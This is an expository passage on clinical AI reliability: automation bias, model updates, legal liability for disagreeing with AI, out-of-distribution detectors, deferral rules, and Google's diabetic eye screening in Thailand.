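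A machine doesn't need to be humanlike for users to predict it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator. It is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people know what to expect of it and rely on it without hesitation. They add that a humanlike tool might be easier to predict but less useful, because it would share its user's weaknesses. A program that misread exactly the films that radiologists misread would not surprise them, but it would be a poor second reader.

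"Mental model" is therefore probably the safer term to use with clinicians, but "theory of mind" better conveys that users can reason about unfamiliar cases. An error boundary learned from experience covers only the kinds of case the user has already seen. A user who also considers what input the model receives and what data it learned from can guess how it will handle a new kind of case. A doctor who has never used Lunit's program on an infant could foresee the thymus error this way.

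### Boundaries that are irregular and move

A more serious objection is that nobody could learn the error boundary of a modern model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how generative AI can answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, and how small changes in wording or format can determine whether it answers correctly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how AI will generalise from task to task, because the models lack abilities that underlie human performance. In the medical tests by Young and colleagues and by Vohra, rotating a photograph or replacing "mole" with "lesion" also sometimes changed the answer. If workers struggled with Marvin's errors when a single rule explained most of them, clinicians are unlikely to learn boundaries like these.

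Updates add to the problem because they can change which cases a model gets wrong after users have learned to recognise them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If she still trusts it on those patients, she may make worse decisions than before, despite its higher accuracy.

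In a 150-round version of the Marvin game, an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers and Marvin did better together when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new errors, these teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the updated Marvin's workers had to learn a new boundary between the cases it got right and the cases it got wrong.

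The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

A compatibility score of 1, or 100%, means that the update introduces no errors in cases where the user could rely on the old model. The researchers simulated updates by training models first on 200 cases and then on 5,000 to predict criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The newer models had a higher AUC in every comparison, but their compatibility ranged from 40% to 76% and was lowest for one of the models that predicted hospital deaths.

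The 40% figure is probably worse than is typical. A new version that got wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right could match the old one's accuracy only if the old one had been right on at most 62.5% of cases. AUC can rise even when accuracy at a particular cut-off falls, which may be what happened here. Going from 200 training cases to 5,000 is also a far bigger change than most products undergo in one update. Bansal and colleagues found that developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during retraining, and that some of the improvement in compatibility comes with little loss of performance.

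Some of what a user learns about a model remains useful after an update. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, in informal studies, people's ability to predict one model carried over to another, but the researchers still recommend a familiarisation stage after every major update. Knowledge of the training data should stay useful for longer than knowledge of particular behaviours. A new version of a chest X-ray program may stop misreading monitor leads, but if its developer still trained it only on adult films, a doctor has the same reason to doubt it on infants.

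The objection therefore applies much less to learning a rough boundary than to learning a detailed one. A doctor can be wary of all infants' films without knowing which ones the program will misread. The drawback of this rough rule is that about three-quarters of the results it casts doubt on will be right. The doctor also needs to have been told what the training data contained. Developers of general chatbots rarely disclose this in detail, so users have no such rule and have to learn the boundary from experience, even though it is irregular and likely to move.

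## Why clinicians accept a wrong answer

Clinicians who don't notice that a model is unsuited to a patient can still reject its answer if it looks wrong. The fourth premise is that they tend to accept it instead. In several experiments, clinicians accepted wrong answers from AI, but these experiments mostly used ordinary cases rather than cases unlike the training data.

### Automation bias and over-reliance

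Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Researchers can count the decisions in which this happens if they know the right answers. Automation bias, the user's tendency to favour an automated recommendation, is one of its possible causes.

Suppose a family doctor reads chest films poorly and has a program that is right for 95% of her patients. She does best by following it every time, which means accepting all of its errors. Accepting them counts as over-reliance, but she isn't biased, because she has no better evidence than the program's answer. Another doctor might make the same mistake as the program before seeing its answer. Most counts of over-reliance would include him too, although the program didn't influence him.

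Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on a false finding, such as the four-month-old girl's "consolidation", and an error of omission when they overlook something because the model didn't flag it. Each abnormal film that Lunit's program left unmarked could have led to an error of omission.

### Wrong suggestions on ordinary cases

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They showed a suggested rating with each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among the most experienced.

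Clinicians may accept some wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with automation. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. People may find it hard to disregard a definite answer once they have seen it.

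In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 20 radiology residents at two stages of training. The residents read 15 written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the chance of cancer, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. For every case, half of the residents saw an estimate that matched the experts' view, and half saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

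| Residents and cases | With a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. Their median confidence was 3 out of 5 for the wrong estimates, compared with 4 for the right ones. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5.

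The study is small, with only 25 decisions behind each percentage in the cancer rows. No resident worked without an AI estimate, so part of the gap may come from right estimates helping rather than wrong ones misleading. The advanced residents also had an easier task than the radiologists reading mammograms, because they were given descriptions of the findings and only had to interpret them.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The size does seem uncertain, but there is less doubt that wrong advice makes diagnoses less accurate. It lowered accuracy in all three experiments, and Sánchez describes a trial in which it also misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

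### When the input itself is unfamiliar

These researchers planted wrong answers in ordinary cases. Their results are evidence about how often clinicians accept wrong answers in general, but premise 4 concerns wrong answers about patients the model wasn't trained for. Acceptance could be lower for such patients, because the model's answer may be so odd that anyone would reject it, as when it labels a face as a vascular lesion. It could also be higher, because a doctor who rarely sees infants is less sure of her own reading of an infant's film and has more reason to rely on the program.

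Very few experiments have varied the input. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked laypeople to make predictions with an AI's help. Two of the three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, each using a different set of records. The third was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers could train a model on older defendants and test it on younger ones, much like using an X-ray program trained on adults to read children's X-rays.

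The researchers expected people to notice the AI's mistakes more easily on unfamiliar cases, and in the reoffending tasks they did. Participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones and accepted fewer of its wrong answers. On unfamiliar cases, people working with the AI occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone, whereas on familiar cases they tended to do worse. These results are evidence against premise 4. In the profession task, however, participants agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar biographies, although people probably know more about professions than about reoffending.

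In Chiang and Yin's experiment (*You'd Better Stop!*, 2021), laypeople relied on a model more when the data were unlike its training data than when they were similar.

There are too few experiments, and their results conflict too much, to tell whether unfamiliar inputs make people more or less careful. None of these tasks was clinical, and the participants had no professional training to draw on. A paediatric radiologist can often see the answer on the film, but even an expert can't read from a file whether someone will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet.

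The evidence on how clinicians respond when an AI is given unfamiliar inputs is mostly anecdotal. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by researchers who build medical visualisation tools, describes physicians who trusted a program that outlines the colon. Its developers had tested it on images from three machines, and the physicians probably didn't know how little variety that covered. The article also describes clinicians who trusted every prediction from another healthcare model, including some that the research team knew were wrong. It doesn't report how often either happened.

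An experiment suggests why an unsuitable input that looks ordinary might be dangerous. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 American clinicians label the medical terms in patients' notes, using a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The software suggested ten labels for each term, and clinicians could search for a better one if none was right.

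For some terms that were hard for the software, its ten suggestions never included the right label, and clinicians searched further for at least 82% of these. The researchers also removed the right label from the suggestions for some terms that the software normally handled well. Clinicians searched further for only 73% of those terms and labelled 53% of them correctly, compared with 76% among clinicians who had the full suggestions or none at all. They checked less when they expected the software to be right, though they still checked most of the time. A clinician looking at a chest film from an unfamiliar scanner is probably in the same position, because they can't tell from the film that the program will struggle.

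### A blood-clot program over five years

Clinicians use the same program for years, much longer than the hours an experiment lasts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a working paper by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), studies a program that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. An American hospital system installed it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, although nearly half of the scans date from before the program was installed. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. The radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

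In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the program found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the program's negative results and 84% of its positive ones, and the paper concludes that they accept negative results more readily. But clots are rare in these scans. A radiologist who ignored the program and diagnosed clots in a random 10% of scans would agree with about 90% of its negative results and only 10% of its positive ones. Most of the agreement on negative results could therefore occur even if radiologists did not trust the program.

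Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the fall from 30% to 12% reflects learning or growing deference. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its answers. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

Follow-up scans give weak evidence that radiologists were often right to reject the program's flags. Some patients whose radiologist had rejected a flag had another scan within 30 days. In 65% of these cases, the radiologist and program then agreed that there was no clot, and in 31% they agreed that there was one. However, the percentages imply only about 26 patients, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

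The program flagged about 10.7% of scans. If that share stayed constant, accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% would add nearly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear rise in the diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could easily hide an increase of that size. The program may also have raised fewer false alarms over time, in which case radiologists could have rejected a smaller share of its flags without changing their habits.

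Radiologists differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Even after five years, some rejected half of the program's flags while others accepted nearly all. At the 95th percentile of each year's rejection rates, radiologists rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% in the second year and 50% in the fifth. The paper suggests that some radiologists may have deferred to the program too much and then returned to using their own judgment. These figures are uncertain because the typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and so would have seen only around seven flags a year, and because the radiologists at the top of the range were not necessarily the same people each year.

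Radiologists may also have agreed with the program without being influenced by it, since they had usually opened the scan before the alert appeared and might have found the clot anyway. To separate learning from deference, researchers would need an independent diagnosis for each scan, which would show whether radiologists had become better at rejecting false alarms in particular. The paper doesn't include these diagnoses or report separately on scans unlike those the program learned from. If radiologists did become more deferential over thousands of ordinary scans, they could also defer to the program on an unusual one.

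### Correcting the model, and ignoring it

Clinicians can be good at catching a model's mistakes. In the second part of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the software filled in many of the labels, and 85% of those were right. The median clinician accepted only 17% of the wrong ones. One accepted 8% and another 58%, and neither rate matched how well that clinician did the task without this help. A wrong label in a note is presumably easier to catch than a wrong rating of a mammogram, because the text beside the label usually makes the meaning clear.

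But some of the errors they accepted were strange. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted the software's suggestion of "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Clinicians who received filled-in labels also missed more of the terms that the software had left blank, finding 58% of them, compared with 74% for those who worked without the labels. Yet in the exit survey, every clinician with filled-in labels believed the labels had made the remaining terms easier to find.

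Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. The radiologists in the Stanford experiment gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Distrusting all diagnostic AI could lead to avoidable deaths. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, included in Sánchez's review, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Clinicians who rejected every AI answer they were unsure about would lose some of this benefit for patients on whom the model works well.

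In these experiments, clinicians accepted anywhere from a small minority of wrong answers to most of them, depending on the task and the person, so Premise 4 is too sweeping if it means that clinicians accept whatever a model produces. They seem to accept wrong answers most often when they can't easily check them, as when a non-specialist reads an unfamiliar film.

### How the answer key changes the count

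A measure of over-reliance depends on which answers researchers treat as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much this matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right on 35 of the 50, according to the labels in the public collection that supplied the images.

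A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again without seeing the original labels. They judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. They changed five of the other 27 from healthy to arthritic.

Over-reliance made up 15.6% of the students' decisions under the original labels and 7.8% under the panel's labels. Part of the drop came from counting only the 27 images that the panel could grade, for which the original labels gave 11.4%. The rest came from the five labels that the panel changed. On three of those images, the new label matched the AI's answer of "arthritis", so 101 decisions to agree with the AI changed from over-reliance to correct answers. On the other two, the new label contradicted the AI's answer of "healthy", so 51 decisions to agree with it became over-reliance.

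These percentages are shares of all decisions, but premise 4 is only about cases where the AI is wrong. In those cases, the students accepted the AI's answer 52% of the time when the original labels are used to judge it, and 35% when the panel's labels are used. This drop is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

The students also gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. On the 27 images, 7.8% amounts to about 107 decisions, but students changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 40 times after seeing the AI's answer (and from wrong to right 61 times). So in most of the 107 cases, the student had already made the same mistake. If an experiment recorded only final answers, the AI would appear to have caused all 107 mistakes.

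Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel was right and the original labels wrong. The panel's three members often disagreed, and on average they graded more severely than the original readers. High-school students are also poor stand-ins for clinicians. But the same arithmetic applies to any study, and borderline cases are common in medicine. This problem matters less when researchers plant large errors, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did, because a small change in the answer key wouldn't make those suggestions right.

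### Time and workload

A clinician may accept a wrong answer because checking takes time. Lunit's program was wrong on about 3% of the films of older children and about a quarter of those of children aged two or under. If a careful second look catches half of the program's errors, a doctor would catch one or two errors per 100 older children and 12 or 13 per 100 younger ones. Someone who has mostly used the program on older children has learned that second looks rarely find an error. If she doesn't know that the program is wrong more often on the younger children, she has no reason to spend more time on their films.

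Hospitals adopt AI partly to save time. In the Swedish screening trial, it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Part of that saving would disappear if someone had to repeat every reading in full to catch the AI's mistakes.

There is little direct evidence that tired or hurried clinicians defer to AI more. In the blood-clot study, radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, as expected if tiredness increased deference, but the differences between shifts were not statistically significant. They also rejected slightly more at weekends than on weekdays, and the time of day is only a rough guide to how busy a radiologist is. In the labelling experiment, the fastest clinicians tended to make more errors, and the clinician with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice as long as the median. But these clinicians chose their own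 pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

Long use of AI could also weaken a clinician's ability to check it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before AI became routine and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop.

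### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor who rejects a correct AI answer may have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) describes research with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

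More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Participants were more lenient if the AI had also found nothing, or if the radiologist had disagreed with the AI but they learned how often it made mistakes.

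The radiologist's workflow also affected how jurors judged them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered the brain bleed case. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already in view, nearly 75% found that they had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the second reading did not help the patient.

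Following AI advice seems to carry less risk of liability than one might expect. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, from Relias Media, reports that researchers reached this conclusion from an experiment about the dose of a chemotherapy drug.

If doctors believe this, they have a reason to accept an answer they doubt. A doctor who wrongly overrides the 88% on the infant's film leaves a record showing that the AI was right. If she follows it and the girl is healthy, the likely result is an unnecessary course of antibiotics, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and lead to extra scans and anxiety for patients. Doctors also have a reason to agree when a program finds nothing, because agreeing gives them some protection if they and the program both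 missed something.

However, the experiments measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behavior. Participants judged short written cases, whereas most real malpractice claims settle out of court. In the radiology cases, the AI was right whenever the radiologist disagreed with it. Jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who rejected a program's answer about a child when the program was designed for adults, especially if a lawyer explained the mismatch.

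Medical Protection, a British body that supports clinicians facing claims, warns that they could face blame whether they reject a sound AI answer or follow a bad one (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would make it legally safer to overrule an AI recommendation.

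The association also wants manufacturers, rather than physicians, to be liable when an AI product injures a patient. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), this would protect physicians who use the product as intended. It would presumably not protect a doctor who followed an answer about a four-month-old from a program meant for adults.

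## Interfaces and hospital checks that stop unsuitable inputs

If Lunit's program had refused the four-month-old girl's film, no doctor would have had to decide whether to accept or overrule an 88% output. Refusal works equally well when the doctor is tired, worried about lawsuits or unfamiliar with the idea of a training distribution. But software can only refuse cases it can distinguish from ordinary ones, and a patient whose case is refused still needs a diagnosis from someone.

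### Rules that read the image file

The simplest check compares the image's header with a list of conditions before the model runs. For an adult chest X-ray program, the list might require a chest film, a frontal view and a patient aged 18 or over. If a film fails any of these, the user sees the reason instead of a score.

Radiology societies warn that a film's data fields are often empty, so the software needs a rule for films with missing data. If it accepts them, an infant's film will reach a model meant for adults whenever a clerk forgets to enter the date of birth. If it rejects them, a hospital with incomplete records can't use the program for many of its adult patients.

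Where to set the age limit is also a choice. In the South Korean study, refusing only children aged two or under would have stopped about four-fifths of the errors and kept the program's mostly correct answers for older children. However, nobody could have known to set the limit there without first testing the program on children. A hospital that has no such test can only use the maker's limit and go without the program's answers for older children.

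Headers also have fields for slice thickness and the patient's position in the scanner. Rules based on these fields could have blocked the thick-slice scans on which a nodule detector missed most of the nodules in children, and the scans of patients lying face down on which a radiotherapy program missed whole organs.

Other mismatches are not recorded in the header. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ink drawn on the skin before a photograph. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, such marks can change a skin model's accuracy, and clinics differ in how often they use them. A rule that checks the header also can't detect a disease that was absent from training, because nobody has diagnosed the patient yet. Software has to examine the image itself to catch these cases.

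### How a detector measures unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence, rejecting any case where the top answer has a low percentage. This fails when the model is confident about unfamiliar inputs, and it is sometimes more confident about those than about familiar ones.

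In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations, then tested it on robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The model's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar instrument a grasper, and 94% when it gave one of the robotic instruments that label.

Most of the better detectors instead use the model's features, which are long lists of numbers that the network computes between the image and the final answer. Each number responds to some pattern in the image. A widely used detector takes the list f(x) that one layer produces for input x and measures, in four steps, its Mahalanobis distance from the lists that the training cases produced.

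1. For each class c, such as melanoma, average f(x) over all the training cases in that class. Call the result μ_c, the class's typical list.
2. Measure how the training cases scatter around their own class's average, and pool the scatter over all classes into one table, the covariance Σ. The table records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class and keep the smallest: D² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
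4. Choose a threshold that 95% of held-back familiar cases fall below, and refuse anything above it.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by how much that feature usually varies. Suppose there are only two features, unrelated to each other, and the first typically varies by 1 unit among training cases and the second by 4. A new image that differs from the nearest class average by 3 units in only the first feature has a distance of 3 / 1 = 3, which is unusual. The same difference in only the second feature gives a distance of 3 / 4 = 0.75, which is ordinary. The detector therefore reacts more strongly to a change in a feature that hardly varied in training than to an equal change in one that varied a lot.

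This method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so a developer can add it to a finished model.

### What detectors catch

Park and colleagues added a Mahalanobis detector to the three health models they had tested on near and far inputs. They set it to pass 95% of familiar cases.

| Model | Unfamiliar input | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Faces | 100% |
| Skin lesions | Animals and vehicles | 99.8% |
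| Skin lesions | Another skin-lesion collection | 10.1% |
| Lung sounds | Sounds from YouTube | 98.0% |
| Lung sounds | A different stethoscope | 45.6% |
| Parkinson's tremor | Healthy people imitating patients | 98.0% |

Refusing 10.1% is a weak result, because the detector also refuses 5% of familiar images. This may partly be because the two skin collections are closely related (Park and colleagues describe one as an earlier version of the other), so many of the images may not have been very unfamiliar. That explanation doesn't apply to the stethoscope recordings. The lung-sound model was right on about 7 of those 336 recordings, and the detector let about 183 of them through, so at least 176 wrong answers would have reached the user.

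A second detector, which compares how features occur together, flagged more of the images from the other skin collection (25.9%) but slightly fewer of the faces (95.0%). A third, which uses the raw scores behind the softmax percentages, flagged none of the faces. Its inventors recommend retraining the model to suit the detector, which the researchers had not done.

Detectors still have not solved the problem. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 of them on 14 medical datasets built around three models: one that classifies cells on tissue slides, one that names surgical instruments, and one that looks for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. When set to accept 95% of familiar cases, the Mahalanobis detector also accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar inputs that resembled them. The plain confidence check accepted 92%, compared with the 95% that would get through if 5% of all images were refused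 at random.

The detector's performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On brain scans, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.96 for near inputs, meaning that it almost always gave an unfamiliar scan a higher score than a familiar one. Its AUC for near inputs was 0.63 on tissue slides and 0.76 on surgical videos. For far inputs on surgical videos, which were views of the inside of the bowel and of eye surgery, the AUC was only 0.51, about as good as guessing. Even very different images can therefore be hard to detect, despite the perfect score on faces.

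The detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers had by far the best results in the comparison, letting through only 12% of near inputs, but Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. It draws on early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it detects a new scanner well. It did much worse when the scanner and hospital stayed the same and only the type of cell changed, which is similar to meeting a new disease on a familiar scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned every detector on samples of unfamiliar data, which a hospital can't do for an input it doesn't expect.

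A buyer should also ask which images the maker used to test a detector. Detectors that did best on everyday photographs tended to do worse on medical images, and vice versa. The medical tests also cover only some kinds of model. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival, notes that most work on detection has concerned models that classify images or outline structures in them.

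Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors and found a stranger weakness. They trained models to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones using photographs without ink, then tested them on photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ink looks less like a reddish lesion and might be expected to be easier to detect.

They recoloured the colour charts in some photographs and tested again, to check that the photographs with black marks weren't harder for other reasons. They attribute the results to the division by usual variation. Colour seems to vary a lot among the training images, as the second feature did in the example, so the detector treats even a large change of colour as ordinary. Removing the features that carried this variation reduced the problem for several detectors.

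Feature-based detectors performed best in the comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, but their performance also fell the most when Anthony and colleagues changed the colour. A hospital that chose its detector from a performance ranking could easily end up with one that misses the ink its own surgeons use.

### The consequence for 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 scans, 20 of which are out-of-distribution (an illustrative number, since nobody knows the true share). A detector set to pass 95% of familiar scans would wrongly reject 49 of the other 980. How many of the 20 it catches depends on how unfamiliar they are.

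| Unfamiliar scans | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, all caught | 20 | 0 | 49 | 29% |
| Near, half caught | 10 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Near, a tenth caught | 2 | 18 | 49 | 4% |

In the last row, the model still receives 949 scans, of which 18 (1.9%) are unfamiliar. Without a detector, 2% would be unfamiliar.

A model can still be right about an unfamiliar scan. Suppose it is wrong on 26% of unfamiliar scans and 8% of familiar ones, as the skin-lesion model was. The two unfamiliar scans caught in the last row would then have produced an average of about 0.5 wrong answers. The 49 familiar scans refused by mistake would have produced about four, if the detector is equally likely to refuse scans the model gets right and scans it gets wrong. Most of the errors prevented would therefore be on familiar scans, and refusing 51 scans at random would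 have prevented nearly as many errors.

A hospital can loosen the threshold so that the detector refuses only 1% of familiar scans. This cuts the false alarms from 49 to about 10, but the detector will also catch fewer unsuitable scans. Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on who else can read the scans. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway loses a second opinion on 49 of them, but if the model is the only reader available that day, 49 patients go home without a result.

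### Abstention and deferral to a human

Even a simple abstention rule can be useful. The coeliac disease model that Jaeckle and colleagues tested missed 17 cases. If it had withheld its answer for every child in the uncertain range, a pathologist would have had to examine 104 of the 708 biopsies, or about 15%, including all 17 missed cases.

That rule considers only how sure the model is. In learned deferral, developers train a system to predict whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be wrong about a particular case. It passes the case to the clinician when

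P(model wrong given x) > P(clinician wrong given x) + c

where c is the cost of the clinician's time, expressed as the extra risk of error the hospital would accept to save it. Suppose the model has an 8% chance of being wrong about a film, a radiologist has a 5% chance, and c is 2 percentage points. Since 8 is more than 7, the film goes to the radiologist. If the only doctor on duty has a 7% chance of being wrong, the model keeps it.

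The system estimates both chances from past cases in which the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the truth are all known. If none of those cases was an infant, its estimate of the model's error on an infant's film is as unreliable as the model's own 88%. It could leave the film to the model instead of passing it to the clinician, because the model does well on adult films with similar shadows. The melanoma models that could decline to answer had the same problem, as they declined unfamiliar diseases no more often than melanomas. Learned deferral is therefore better suited to dividing ordinary cases between the model and clinicians, with an age rule applied first to exclude infants.

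Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, wants developers to prove that a model's uncertainty rises as its inputs move away from the training data, so that it hands cases over to a person when it should. This demand is sensible, but the article is a viewpoint and does not test whether meeting it helps patients.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

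Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand shows the problems that can arise when a system refuses inputs. Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but it had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

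Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that most nurses felt able to tell whether the disease was present but not how severe it was. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got an answer one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got a reply within days. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks.

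Google's system was supposed to give a result in less than ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. Besides faster results, the nurses expected to learn from its answers, and several wanted to use them as proof for doctors who dismissed the nurses' readings.

Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics in two provinces, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. The developers had trained the system on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any below a certain standard, and it rejected more than a fifth of those taken in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many of the pictures were blurred or had dark areas. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that such flaws might hide parts of the eye that the system needs to see to give a definite result.

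Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Anyone who didn't make the trip would presumably have gone unscreened, although an ophthalmologist might have been able to read the same photograph under the old system. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip pointless. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

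The system also had to send each photograph over the internet for analysis, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The refusals may well have prevented errors, but nobody reports how often the system would have been wrong on the rejected photographs, or how often the nurses were right that they showed no disease. Still, the system rejected a fifth of the photographs, which is a very large share for a safety check and four times the 5% in the example of 1,000 scans. A busy clinic with poor lighting normally produces unsuitable photographs like these, and Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the model's quality thresholds and clinics with few resources.

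During the study, the researchers stopped automatically sending these patients to an ophthalmologist. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patients' records, so that only those who needed the trip had to make it. This kept the protection against a wrong answer from the model and removed much of the burden on patients, but it used specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

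The system seems to have worked well on the photographs it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study that Google helped fund, reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image. Specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients onward for reasons that included unreadable photographs, disease and poor eyesight, so we can't tell from the total how many referrals came from image quality alone.

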